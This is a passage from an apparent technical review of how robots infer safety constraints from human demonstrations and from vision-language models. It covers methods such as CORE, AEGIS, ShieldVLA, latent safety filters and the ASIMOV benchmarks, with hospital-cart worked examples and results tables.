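All these methods return one best guess. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a network that outputs a Beta distribution over how permissible each action is. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.03. A cautious robot could treat an action with the first distribution as doubtful and one with the second as permitted.

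In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) also estimate how serious each constraint violation is. A person sorts demonstrations, including bad ones, into ranked groups and indicates how far apart the groups are. The algorithm then samples combinations of constraints and penalties, favouring those that reproduce the ranking.

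A standard preference model records only which demonstration is better. If the better one scores 3 points more, the model assigns it a 95% chance of winning the comparison, so training does little to increase the estimated penalty. Papadimitriou and Brown subtract a margin from the better demonstration's score. A margin of 3 lowers that chance to 50%, so the estimated penalty has to grow. In one of their test environments, entering one region carries a penalty of 10 points and entering another carries a penalty of 100. The aim is to recover both the regions and the difference between their penalties.

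### From the 2022 benchmark to learning without unsafe data

Before 2022, researchers mostly tested their methods on environments they had built themselves. Liu, Luo and colleagues then introduced a shared benchmark that includes grids, five simulated robots with limits on their position, and highway driving based on recorded traffic, with limits on speed and distance between cars. Nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers obey, so they added known limits and trained artificial experts to respect them. They then trained a new policy under each inferred constraint and measured how often the policy broke the true constraint and how much reward it collected before its first violation.

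These measures test the resulting behaviour rather than the constraint itself, so a constraint that forbids far too much can still score well if the extra restrictions do not interfere with the task being tested. Artificial experts also lack human habits and moods.

Many of these methods need examples of unsafe behaviour, either from a policy that breaks limits while it learns or from recordings. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, removed this requirement in October 2026 by having a computer imagine the violations. Their method has four steps:

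1. Learn a model of the robot's dynamics from the safe demonstrations.
2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and use the model to predict what would follow from 64 random variations of its actions.
3. Keep the variations with a higher predicted return than the demonstrated actions, counting an estimate of the reward still to come after the 24 steps.
4. Train a neural network to classify those variations as unsafe, while the demonstrations roughly satisfy the KKT conditions.

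The third step relies on the demonstrator being optimal. An optimal demonstrator would have preferred any variation that earned more and respected every limit, so a variation that earned more but was not chosen must break a limit that the demonstrator was obeying. In five simulated tasks, at least 92% of the selected variations contained a real violation.

The table compares the method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from a fixed dataset but needs recordings that may include violations. It gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, in which each method's policy broke the true limit.

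| Robot | What the hidden rule limits | ICSDICE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The method needed both imagined violations and the KKT conditions. The true speed limit for Ant permits 77% of the steps in a set of recordings. A network trained only on imagined violations permitted none of those steps, one trained only on the KKT conditions permitted 99%, and the full method permitted 68%.

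The improvement is large, but every result comes from simulation, and 74 violations in 1,000 steps is far from safe. The phrase "without unsafe data" applies only to learning the constraint. In these five tasks, the policies learned from recordings that included violations, although a filter first removed the steps that the learned constraint classed as unsafe.

### What demonstrations cannot reveal

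#### A ban or a dislike

Either a constraint or a low reward can explain the same behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an expert always chooses a path worth 9 points over one worth 10. The 10-point path could be off limits, or it could carry a hidden penalty of, say, 1.5 points, which would reduce its value to 8.5.

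The two explanations lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If the second path's value falls to 8, a robot that inferred a penalty switches to the first path, while a robot that inferred a ban does not. In an emergency, the cart should cross the rug if the nurses avoid it because it rattles the crockery, but not if they avoid it because a patient's oxygen line runs underneath.

Most methods avoid part of this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known. When Zhang, Chou and Chiu replaced the known reward with the better of their two learned reward models, violations in the task that limits Ant's joint speeds rose from 15.3 to 67.0 per 1,000 steps.

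#### Limits that nobody was tempted to break

In the day room, the balcony route takes 40 seconds. If every two extra seconds make a route 2.7 times less likely, and the rug and the screen are already off limits, the nurses would take the balcony about once for every 148 trips around the edge. Ten trips that all go around the edge are therefore only 1.07 times more likely with a ban on the balcony than without one. The balcony may well be off limits, but these trips are almost no evidence of it.

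In Scobee and Sastry's grid test, their method missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and hardly anyone would have moved that way even without the ban.

Several regions could usually explain the same detour. Most methods choose the smallest, which avoids inferring limits that don't exist but makes them more likely to miss part of a real one. If avoiding the middle of a hazard is enough to explain the demonstrations, the robot may learn to avoid only the middle and drive into the edge.

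#### Mistakes and habits

The maximum-likelihood method can infer a constraint only if every demonstration satisfies it. If one porter uses a closed corridor once in a thousand deliveries, the method can no longer infer that the corridor is closed. Staff may also avoid an open corridor because their friends work along the other one, and more deliveries by the same people make that habit look more like a rule. One delivery each by ten nurses from different shifts is therefore better evidence of a constraint than ten deliveries by one nurse.

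### The demonstrator's body

Scobee and Sastry use the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s². The speed limit comes from the law and the acceleration limit from the engine, but their method treats both as constraints. Only the speed limit should apply to a more powerful car.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that a learned constraint depends on the demonstrator's physical abilities even when it concerns only safety. A demonstrator who never fails also never enters the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. Avoiding failure and avoiding the whole tube therefore lead to the same best policies, so one cannot tell the two constraints apart from safe demonstrations, however many there are.

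They also prove the stronger result that an ideal learner recovers the tube itself, assuming the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube with nonzero probability. An unconstrained policy also visits states inside the tube, so a perfect classifier marks as forbidden exactly the states that only the unconstrained policy reaches. With a limited number of demonstrations, the classifier will also mark some safe but unvisited states as forbidden.

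Qadri and colleagues checked this with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle in about 200 tasks. They inferred one constraint from an agile version of the car and another from a version with weaker speed and steering control. Each constraint resembled the tube they had computed separately for that version. The agile car could turn or stop so quickly that its tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that the methods had seemed to recover the failure set because researchers had often worked with agile systems.

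#### Moving a constraint to another robot

For the hospital cart, which brakes at 1 m/s², the inferred constraint would be $d\ge v^2/2$ instead of $d\ge0$, where $d$ is the gap to a person and $v$ is the cart's speed. A cart with brakes twice as strong can stop from 2 m/s in 1 metre, but this constraint would keep it 2 metres away at that speed, making it safe but needlessly slow.

A cart that brakes at only 0.5 m/s² needs 4 metres to stop. If engineers train it to satisfy the inferred constraint with its own brakes, it learns to start braking 4 metres from the person. If they instead copy the old boundary as its braking point, it starts braking 2 metres away and hits the person at 1.4 m/s.

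Anwar and colleagues had earlier reported success in transferring a constraint to other robots. They used the constraint inferred from Ant to train a simple Point robot and an Ant with two disabled legs, and both reached the expert's level of reward. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented violations, but were so restrictive that the robots did worse than if they had ignored the limit.

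These results are compatible with the theorem because the hidden limit was a location. For the Point robot, Anwar and colleagues trained the constraint network on position alone, so it could not represent a stopping distance that depends on speed. Qadri and colleagues likewise suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on a robot's dynamics. The experiments are good evidence that a learned constraint on location can transfer to a different robot, but they do not show this for a safe following distance, which depends on speed.

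Another remedy that Qadri and colleagues propose, but have not tested, is to collect demonstrations from robots with different dynamics, infer a constraint from each robot's demonstrations, and keep only the states that every constraint forbids. For carts that brake at 1 and 2 m/s², these would be the states with $d<v^2/4$. This set is closer to the true failure set, $d<0$, but it still includes states within the stopping distance of the cart with stronger brakes.

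### Acting on an inferred constraint

Missing a real limit is usually worse than inventing one, because an unnecessary limit, like an unnecessary lock, tends to cost only time. Let $p$ be the probability that the rug is off limits. Suppose that crossing it wrongly means an hour of cleaning, and the detour takes 20 seconds. Avoiding the rug is worthwhile if

$$3600\,p>20\,(1-p),$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above about 0.6%. Even weak evidence is enough to justify the detour until somebody can ask a nurse.

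For the same reason, inferring permission is dangerous. If the method finds no limit on the balcony, the cart should not treat the balcony as safe, since the nurses had little reason to go there. Inferred constraints should therefore only add to the limits engineers have written down.

An inferred constraint is most trustworthy when the demonstrators' goal is well understood and several of them independently passed up an option that would clearly have served it better. The constraint should also concern a place or an object, or come from demonstrations on a robot with the same dynamics. Even then, engineers should test the new policy, because a constraint that explains behaviour in the old task may omit something that matters in the new one.

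Wrongly inferred limits are more dangerous when they apply to emergency actions. Staff who carry soup brake gently, at about 0.3 m/s², to avoid spilling it, so a method could infer that harder braking is forbidden. At 1.2 m/s, a cart that obeyed this limit would need 2.4 metres to stop, instead of 0.72 metres with harder braking. If a child stepped out 1 metre ahead, the cart would hit them at 0.9 m/s. Engineers should therefore exempt emergency braking from any limit that a robot infers by watching people.

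## Taking constraints from language and camera images

Watching people reveals a limit only if someone had a reason to break it. Text and photographs cover many other limits, such as those involving hot stoves, open bottles and wet-floor signs. Large models trained on this material can supply constraints that no engineer wrote. Most of the methods below use a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text and returns text.

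A distance sensor detects the wet-floor sign only as a narrow obstacle, so a filter based on that sensor lets the hospital cart pass right beside it, over the wet patch. A VLM can associate the sign with the floor around it and extend the forbidden area to include that floor.

### From an instruction to a limit

The most direct way to set a limit is to state it in ordinary words, as when a nurse asks the cart to be quiet around a patient's bed. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a system that turns such sentences into limits a filter can enforce. A language model fills in five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning rate. If the request is vague, the model has to choose the numbers.

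Image-segmentation networks then find the object in the camera images, and depth readings place it on a map. Slightly simplified, the condition for the bed is

$$\max\big(d_{\text{bed}}-b,\;v_{\max}-v\big)\ge0 ,$$

where $d_{\text{bed}}$ is the distance to the bed, $b$ the buffer and $v$ the cart's speed. The cart may be far away or slow. With a buffer of 1.5 metres and a limit of 0.3 m/s, it can pass 2 metres from the bed at any speed, but at 1 metre it must slow to 0.3 m/s.

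A predictive filter enforces the condition by simulating 50 random sequences of commands, refining the best, and checking how close each comes to breaking a limit. Random sampling can miss a safe plan, so the filter has no formal guarantee.

In simulated homes and gardens with noise-free sensors, robots told to move slowly near certain objects reached their goal without breaking a limit in 90% of trials, compared with 10% when a filter only prevented collisions. Robots took longer when given vaguer instructions, such as to be extra careful near stairs. They obeyed these instructions in all ten trials but failed to reach their goal within 35 seconds in four of them.

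The language step was fairly reliable. GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, which is much better than guessing a wrong limit. On a real TurtleBot in a cluttered office, the system followed an instruction not to go under a standing desk, though a person still had to think of the desk. A filter that only prevented collisions let the robot take the shortcut beneath it.

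### Reading a scene for hazards

CORE removes that requirement. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, give the robot only a general guideline, such as following pedestrians' social norms, and let a VLM work out the specific limits from what the camera shows. CORE has three stages:

1. The VLM names safe and unsafe regions using four spatial terms: *on*, *near*, *around* and *between*. It might label "on the floor" safe, and "around the wet-floor sign" and "between the cones" unsafe.
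2. A segmentation network finds these regions in the image, and a depth camera projects them onto a floor map with 20-centimetre squares. A square counts as safe if at least half of the points recorded in it were safe.
3. The distance from the robot to the edge of the safe area becomes a control barrier function, and a filter corrects any command that fails its test.

The second stage can delay a correction. If earlier images put 200 safe points in a square, the square stays labelled safe until more than 200 unsafe points have accumulated, even if the VLM has since recognised the hazard.

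Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 runs, the controller steered the robot towards a place it should not enter, such as an area behind a line of cones. In the other half, the planned route was acceptable, and the filter was supposed to leave it unchanged.

| Filter | Acceptable routes completed | Unsafe routes prevented |
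|---|---|---|
| Given the correct constraints | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules written by a language model beforehand | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Collision avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

The language model in the third row wrote its rules before seeing the building. It prevented only one unsafe route in six because it had to rely on generic rules such as avoiding hazard signs. Most of CORE's advantage therefore comes from looking at the scene. On a Boston Dynamics Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE handled 86.6% of both kinds of run correctly.

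The choice of VLM affects both accuracy and speed. On 100 images, Gemma 3 27B labelled 88% of regions correctly and took 4.1 seconds per image, while Qwen3-VL 30B labelled 75% correctly and took 26.6 seconds.

### Passing objects to a barrier layer

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, which adds a safety layer to an existing vision-language-action model for robot arms without retraining it. At the start of a task, a vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and identifies the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds the carton, and two depth cameras record points on its surface. AEGIS encloses these points in the smallest possible ellipsoid, puts another ellipsoid around the robot's gripper, and uses the distance between the two as a barrier function. It corrects a command in about 0.4 milliseconds.

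Hu and colleagues created the SafeLIBERO tasks for this test. With the arm free to move and rotate its gripper, the unprotected VLA avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes and completed 57.8% of tasks. Adding AEGIS raised collision avoidance to 68.9% and task completion to 67.5%. Task completion rose because objects the arm knocks over often block its way to the target.

In the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can leave the arm in a position unlike those in the VLA's training data, for instance higher up, where the VLA behaves erratically and never returns to the task.

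If the VLM reads the scene only once, its reading also goes out of date when objects move. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested this by making an obstacle move for 1.5 seconds during each episode. A filter that located the obstacle perfectly, but only at the start, had collisions in 71% of episodes, averaged over four groups of tasks. Their method, KNOWS, tracks every object at each step and had collisions in 27%.

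KNOWS avoids slow VLM queries by reading one of the VLA's own attention heads, a component that weights different parts of the image. This head reliably indicates which object the arm is reaching for, and KNOWS treats everything else as an obstacle. The extra processing takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available per command. The method works for collisions, but it keeps the same margin around a hot pan as around a cold one. AEGIS and KNOWS both protect only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something.

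### Ratings as training costs

A slow VLM causes no delay if the robot needs it only during training. *ShieldVLA* uses one to rate recorded camera images, then trains the robot's policy on the ratings. For a mobile robot, the VLM answers five questions with a number from 0 to 1:

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
| Is the robot heading towards an obstacle? | 4 |
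| Is it touching one? | 5 |
| How hidden is the obstacle? | 2 |
| How little room is there to manoeuvre? | 3 |

The weighted answers add up to a severity between 0 and 19. People or a simulator then label whole episodes as safe or unsafe, and fitting a standard statistical model to these labels gives the severity at which an image counts as unsafe. If that severity is 8, an image with answers of 0.8, 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.6 counts as unsafe because its severity is 10.8, even though the robot has not touched anything yet.

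A second network learns from these ratings to estimate the worst future safety margin, a learned version of the reachability value function. Training updates improve only the reward where this network predicts that the robot can stay safe, and only safety elsewhere. *SafeVLA* instead applies the same penalty weight to safety violations everywhere.

The comparison below counts an episode as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violation.

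| Simulated task | *SafeVLA*: success | *SafeVLA*: cost | *ShieldVLA*: success | *ShieldVLA*: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car | 22% | 2.66 | 32% | 1.30 |
| TurtleBot navigation | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 59% | 1.82 | 68% | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 34% | 8.98 | 49% | 5.50 |
| Franka arm reaching | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.50 |

*ShieldVLA* reports an average cost reduction of 57%, though the five reductions in this table average about 47%. Either figure is a clear improvement, but the robot still failed or broke a limit in about half of the episodes.

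It is less clear that the VLM's ratings made the robots safer. When the researchers replaced the ratings with a plain record of collisions, the cost fell sharply, to 2.80 on the TurtleBot and 1.20 on the Franka arm, but success also fell, to 31% and 25% respectively. On those tasks, the ratings mainly kept the robot from becoming too cautious to finish. The researchers also wrote the first set of questions, although a larger VLM later proposed more for cases that the original questions ranked wrongly.

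### Limits with no simple formula

All of these systems except *ShieldVLA* express a limit as a distance or a speed. Nobody has such a formula for when sweets will spill from an open bag, because that depends on how the bag folds and where the sweets lie. A *latent safety filter* learns this kind of limit from images instead.

The filter begins with a world model trained on recordings of the robot. The model compresses each camera image into a list of several hundred or more numbers, the *latent state* $z$, and predicts how $z$ changes with each action. People label recorded images according to whether the sweets have spilled, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ is trained to give positive values for safe images and negative values for failures. Reinforcement learning then estimates $Q(z,a)$, the lowest value $\ell$ would reach if the robot took action $a$ and afterwards acted as safely as possible.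 This is the reachability calculation described earlier, applied to the latent state instead of positions and speeds.

#### Why yes-or-no labels make a filter abrupt

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that filters built this way tend to intervene too late and too hard. The hospital cart shows why. At 2 m/s it needs 2 metres to stop. The table compares its value function when $\ell$ is the distance to a person with its value function when $\ell$ is only 1 for "no contact" and −1 for "contact":

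| Gap | Value from distances | Value from labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 | 1 |
| 2.1 m | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.9 m | −0.1 | −1 |

A distance shrinks as the cart approaches, so a barrier function can slow the cart gradually, whereas a label stays at 1 until the last moment, so the filter has to switch straight to full braking.

Nakamura and colleagues proved a bound on how steep the value function can be. If $L_\ell$ is the steepest slope of $\ell$, $L_f$ the most that one step of the dynamics can stretch the difference between two states, and $\gamma$ the discount, then

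$$L_V\le L_\ell\cdot\max\Big\{1,\;\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\}\quad\text{if }\gamma L_f<1 .$$

A gentle $\ell$ therefore ensures a gentle value function. The bound does not prove the reverse, but their simulations show the same problem as the cart example.

The remedy needs no extra labels. Training still raises $\ell$ on safe images and lowers it on failures, but adds a penalty proportional to $(\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert-\beta)^2$ along straight lines between safe and failed latent states. The penalty pushes the slope of $\ell$ towards a chosen value $\beta$, so that $\ell$ falls gradually rather than abruptly.

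A second problem was that the critic estimating $Q$ had learned only from a cautious safety policy that might never pick up the bag, so its estimates for lifting were poor. Nakamura and colleagues therefore took half of the training attempts from the policy that does the task.

#### The bag of sweets

In tests of the filter, a Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. Each version made 20 attempts from each of three starting positions.

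| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth, without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth, with the slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The improved filter guided the gripper to a better grasp, whereas the others only stopped it. No spills in 60 attempts is a good result, but it is still consistent with a true spill rate as high as 5%. Nakamura and colleagues say that the learned components rule out a formal guarantee.

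### One filter for many constraints

A filter trained on spilled sweets does not help with a wine bottle. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tried to train one filter that takes the constraint as text, such as "avoid the milk box". The VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ combines the camera images, the text and the arm's position into one encoding. The filter's critic uses this encoding, so the same scene can be safe under one instruction and unsafe under another.

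They ran 50 simulated scenes per task, with a controller that ignored the constraint:

| Task and measure | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 46% |
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 52% |

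The filter worked well for choosing the right block. For wiping, it prevented only one collision in seven and stopped nearly all the cleaning. Separate filters, each trained for a single object, had a somewhat lower collision rate of 58% when wiping but removed no more dirt. Poor vision was only part of the problem, since the general filter still had collisions in 48% of wiping scenes when given the exact position of every object.

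Tabbara and colleagues tested how well the filter followed the text by steering the arm towards one object that the constraint named and one that it did not. In the block-moving task, the arm hit the named object in 26% of scenes and touched the other in 74%, so the filter was responding to the words. With objects absent from its training, such as a moka pot, the arm hit the named object in 52% of scenes and touched the other in 60%, so the filter barely distinguished between them. New colours affected it less, and with three blocks the robot still followed the right order in 82% of scenes.

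These filters also needed reliable failure labels, which came from the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues instead used eleven VLMs for the labelling, with 250 images of failures and 250 without. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly labelled 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the safe images, while two other models labelled every image safe.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

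Developers can also use a model's common sense by having it write rules. A *robot constitution* is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put in the prompt of the model controlling a robot. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated such rules automatically from photographs of homes and offices in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. A VLM suggests a dangerous change to a photograph, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator makes the change. The VLM then writes several situations for the new image, good and bad instructions for each, and rules against the bad ones. For example, grasping the chainsaw is acceptable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

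The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which also draws on hospital injury reports. Its validation set has 2,273 actions or instructions, and a model has to classify each as undesirable or not. People voted on about half of them. In one example, a robot cook is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged the fire hazard, cited the rule that the instruction would break and proposed turning off the stove first.

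Answers given under the best generated constitution matched people's on 84.3% of questions, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions or none. Automatic revision, which adds nuance to rules that give the wrong answer, raised agreement for another constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%. Because the benchmark concentrates on borderline cases, a disagreement rate of about one in six does not imply that a robot would do something harmful that often. It is still high enough that a robot needs another safeguard in case the rules fail.

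*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which goes beyond judging instructions by adding videos and testing whether models respect a robot's physical limits, such as the weight it can carry. The score for that part is how often a model breaks those limits. In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reported significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Google DeepMind (2026) released ASIMOV-Agentic at the same time. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it tests whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe commands from the model that moves the robot. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests VLAs themselves, using requests that sound harmless but conceal a hazard.

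### Does common sense complete the list?

The argument for using large models to remedy incomplete lists of dangers is that people have written about nearly every household danger, models have trained on that writing, and a robot can query a model about whatever is in front of it. Nobody then has to list the dangers in advance.

CORE is the best evidence for this, because it prevented nearly as many unsafe routes as a filter that had the correct constraints from the start. But the same team chose CORE's four spatial terms and the three kinds of hazard in the test, and the two fit together well. The terms describe regions on a map, such as "around the forklift", so CORE could not express rules like "no peanuts for this guest" or "no blanket on the heater" even if its VLM knew them perfectly.

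A model may also know a rule but fail to notice that it applies. For example, it may know that spills are bad and still miss one in a photograph, as the results on failure labels suggest. Some of the facts it needs are in neither the image nor its training text, such as which patient has an allergy or which corridor the hospital closed this morning.

Large models can therefore supply some of the missing constraints. They are most useful for hazards that are common, visible and much the same everywhere. People still need to tell the robot about private facts and local rules.

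### Three places to fail

When one of these systems lets a robot do harm, at least one of three things has gone wrong:

| Failure | Example with the wet-floor sign | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is not recognised | The VLM treats the sign as furniture | A better model, or asking a person |
| The hazard is in the wrong place | The forbidden area is a metre too far left | Better depth sensing, wider margins |
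| The correction comes too late | The answer arrives when the cart is on the wet patch | A faster model, a slower cart |

The success rates of the stages multiply. If the three stages work 90%, 95% and 98% of the time, each given that the previous one did, the robot avoids about 84% of hazards. A perfect filter would raise this only to 85.5%, because it cannot respond to a hazard missing from its map.

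Ravichandran and colleagues recorded which stage of CORE failed. In simulation, CORE chose the wrong constraints in 3.3% of runs and put them in the wrong place in 1.7%. On the real robot, misplaced constraints were the more common error, at 9.0% compared with 3.9% for wrong constraints, probably because real depth cameras are noisier. They recorded no enforcement failures, but timing was still a problem. In the simulated runs they classed as recognition failures, the VLM identified the hazard too late to prevent the violation.

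Suppose the cart's VLM needs 4.1 seconds per image and starts on the next as soon as it finishes. If a hazard comes into view just after one image is taken, the next image may come 4.1 seconds later, and the VLM needs another 4.1 seconds to process it. At 2 m/s, the cart travels 16.4 metres in that time and needs 2 more to stop. At 0.5 m/s, the total including stopping distance is about 4.2 metres. A robot that depends on a slow model therefore has to move slowly wherever hazards can appear at short range.

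Wider margins can also stop a robot from completing its task. In an office test by Feng, Zhang and Bansal, an older language-based filter drew such a large forbidden area around a standing desk that the robot never reached its goal.

### Which guarantees survive

A barrier function guarantees that the robot stays out of the region on its map. Whether that region contains the hazard is a separate question, so

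$$P(\text{harm})\le P(\text{the constraint misses the hazard})+P(\text{the robot breaks the constraint}).$$

The proofs in earlier sections apply to the second term. The first depends on a fallible model, and only statistics can bound it.

The theorem behind AEGIS guarantees that the gripper never hits the obstacle, provided that the VLM picks the right object and the ellipsoid fully encloses it. Collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes, and Hu and colleagues trace them to wrong objects, wrong locations and parts of the arm that the theorem doesn't cover. To remove stray readings, AEGIS also discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre. These may include real parts of the obstacle, such as the neck of a bottle, which the ellipsoid may then fail to enclose.

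CORE has a statistical guarantee that covers both terms. With its calibrated error rates, at least 90% of journeys should stay out of unsafe regions. The calculation uses the number of images the VLM can process before the robot has travelled 4 metres. Each extra image gives the VLM another chance to detect a sign, but if it misses the sign once, it will probably miss it again. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore assume a lower detection rate and reserve a third of the permitted risk for scenes where the VLM never succeeds. The guarantee holds only if those allowances are large enough, and the team calibrated the error rates on images from its own test environments. CORE prevented 28 of 30 unsafe routes, which fits the 90% figure but is also compatible with a true rate of about 80%.

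*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that conformal prediction can give learned filters a similar guarantee. The guarantee requires new scenes to resemble the calibration scenes, which is hard to ensure for a robot meant to cope with unfamiliar ones.

Only constraints that do not depend on the model keep their full guarantees. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system that has such constraints, because it puts reasoning about meaning above separate low-level systems for collision avoidance. A laser scanner and a verified controller can stop the cart before it touches anyone, whether or not a VLM recognises the wet-floor sign. Like limits inferred from demonstrations, the VLM's constraints should only add to the ones engineers wrote, and they should give way in an emergency. Otherwise, a hazard that the VLM wrongly detects behind the cart could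 prevent it from backing away from a person in front.
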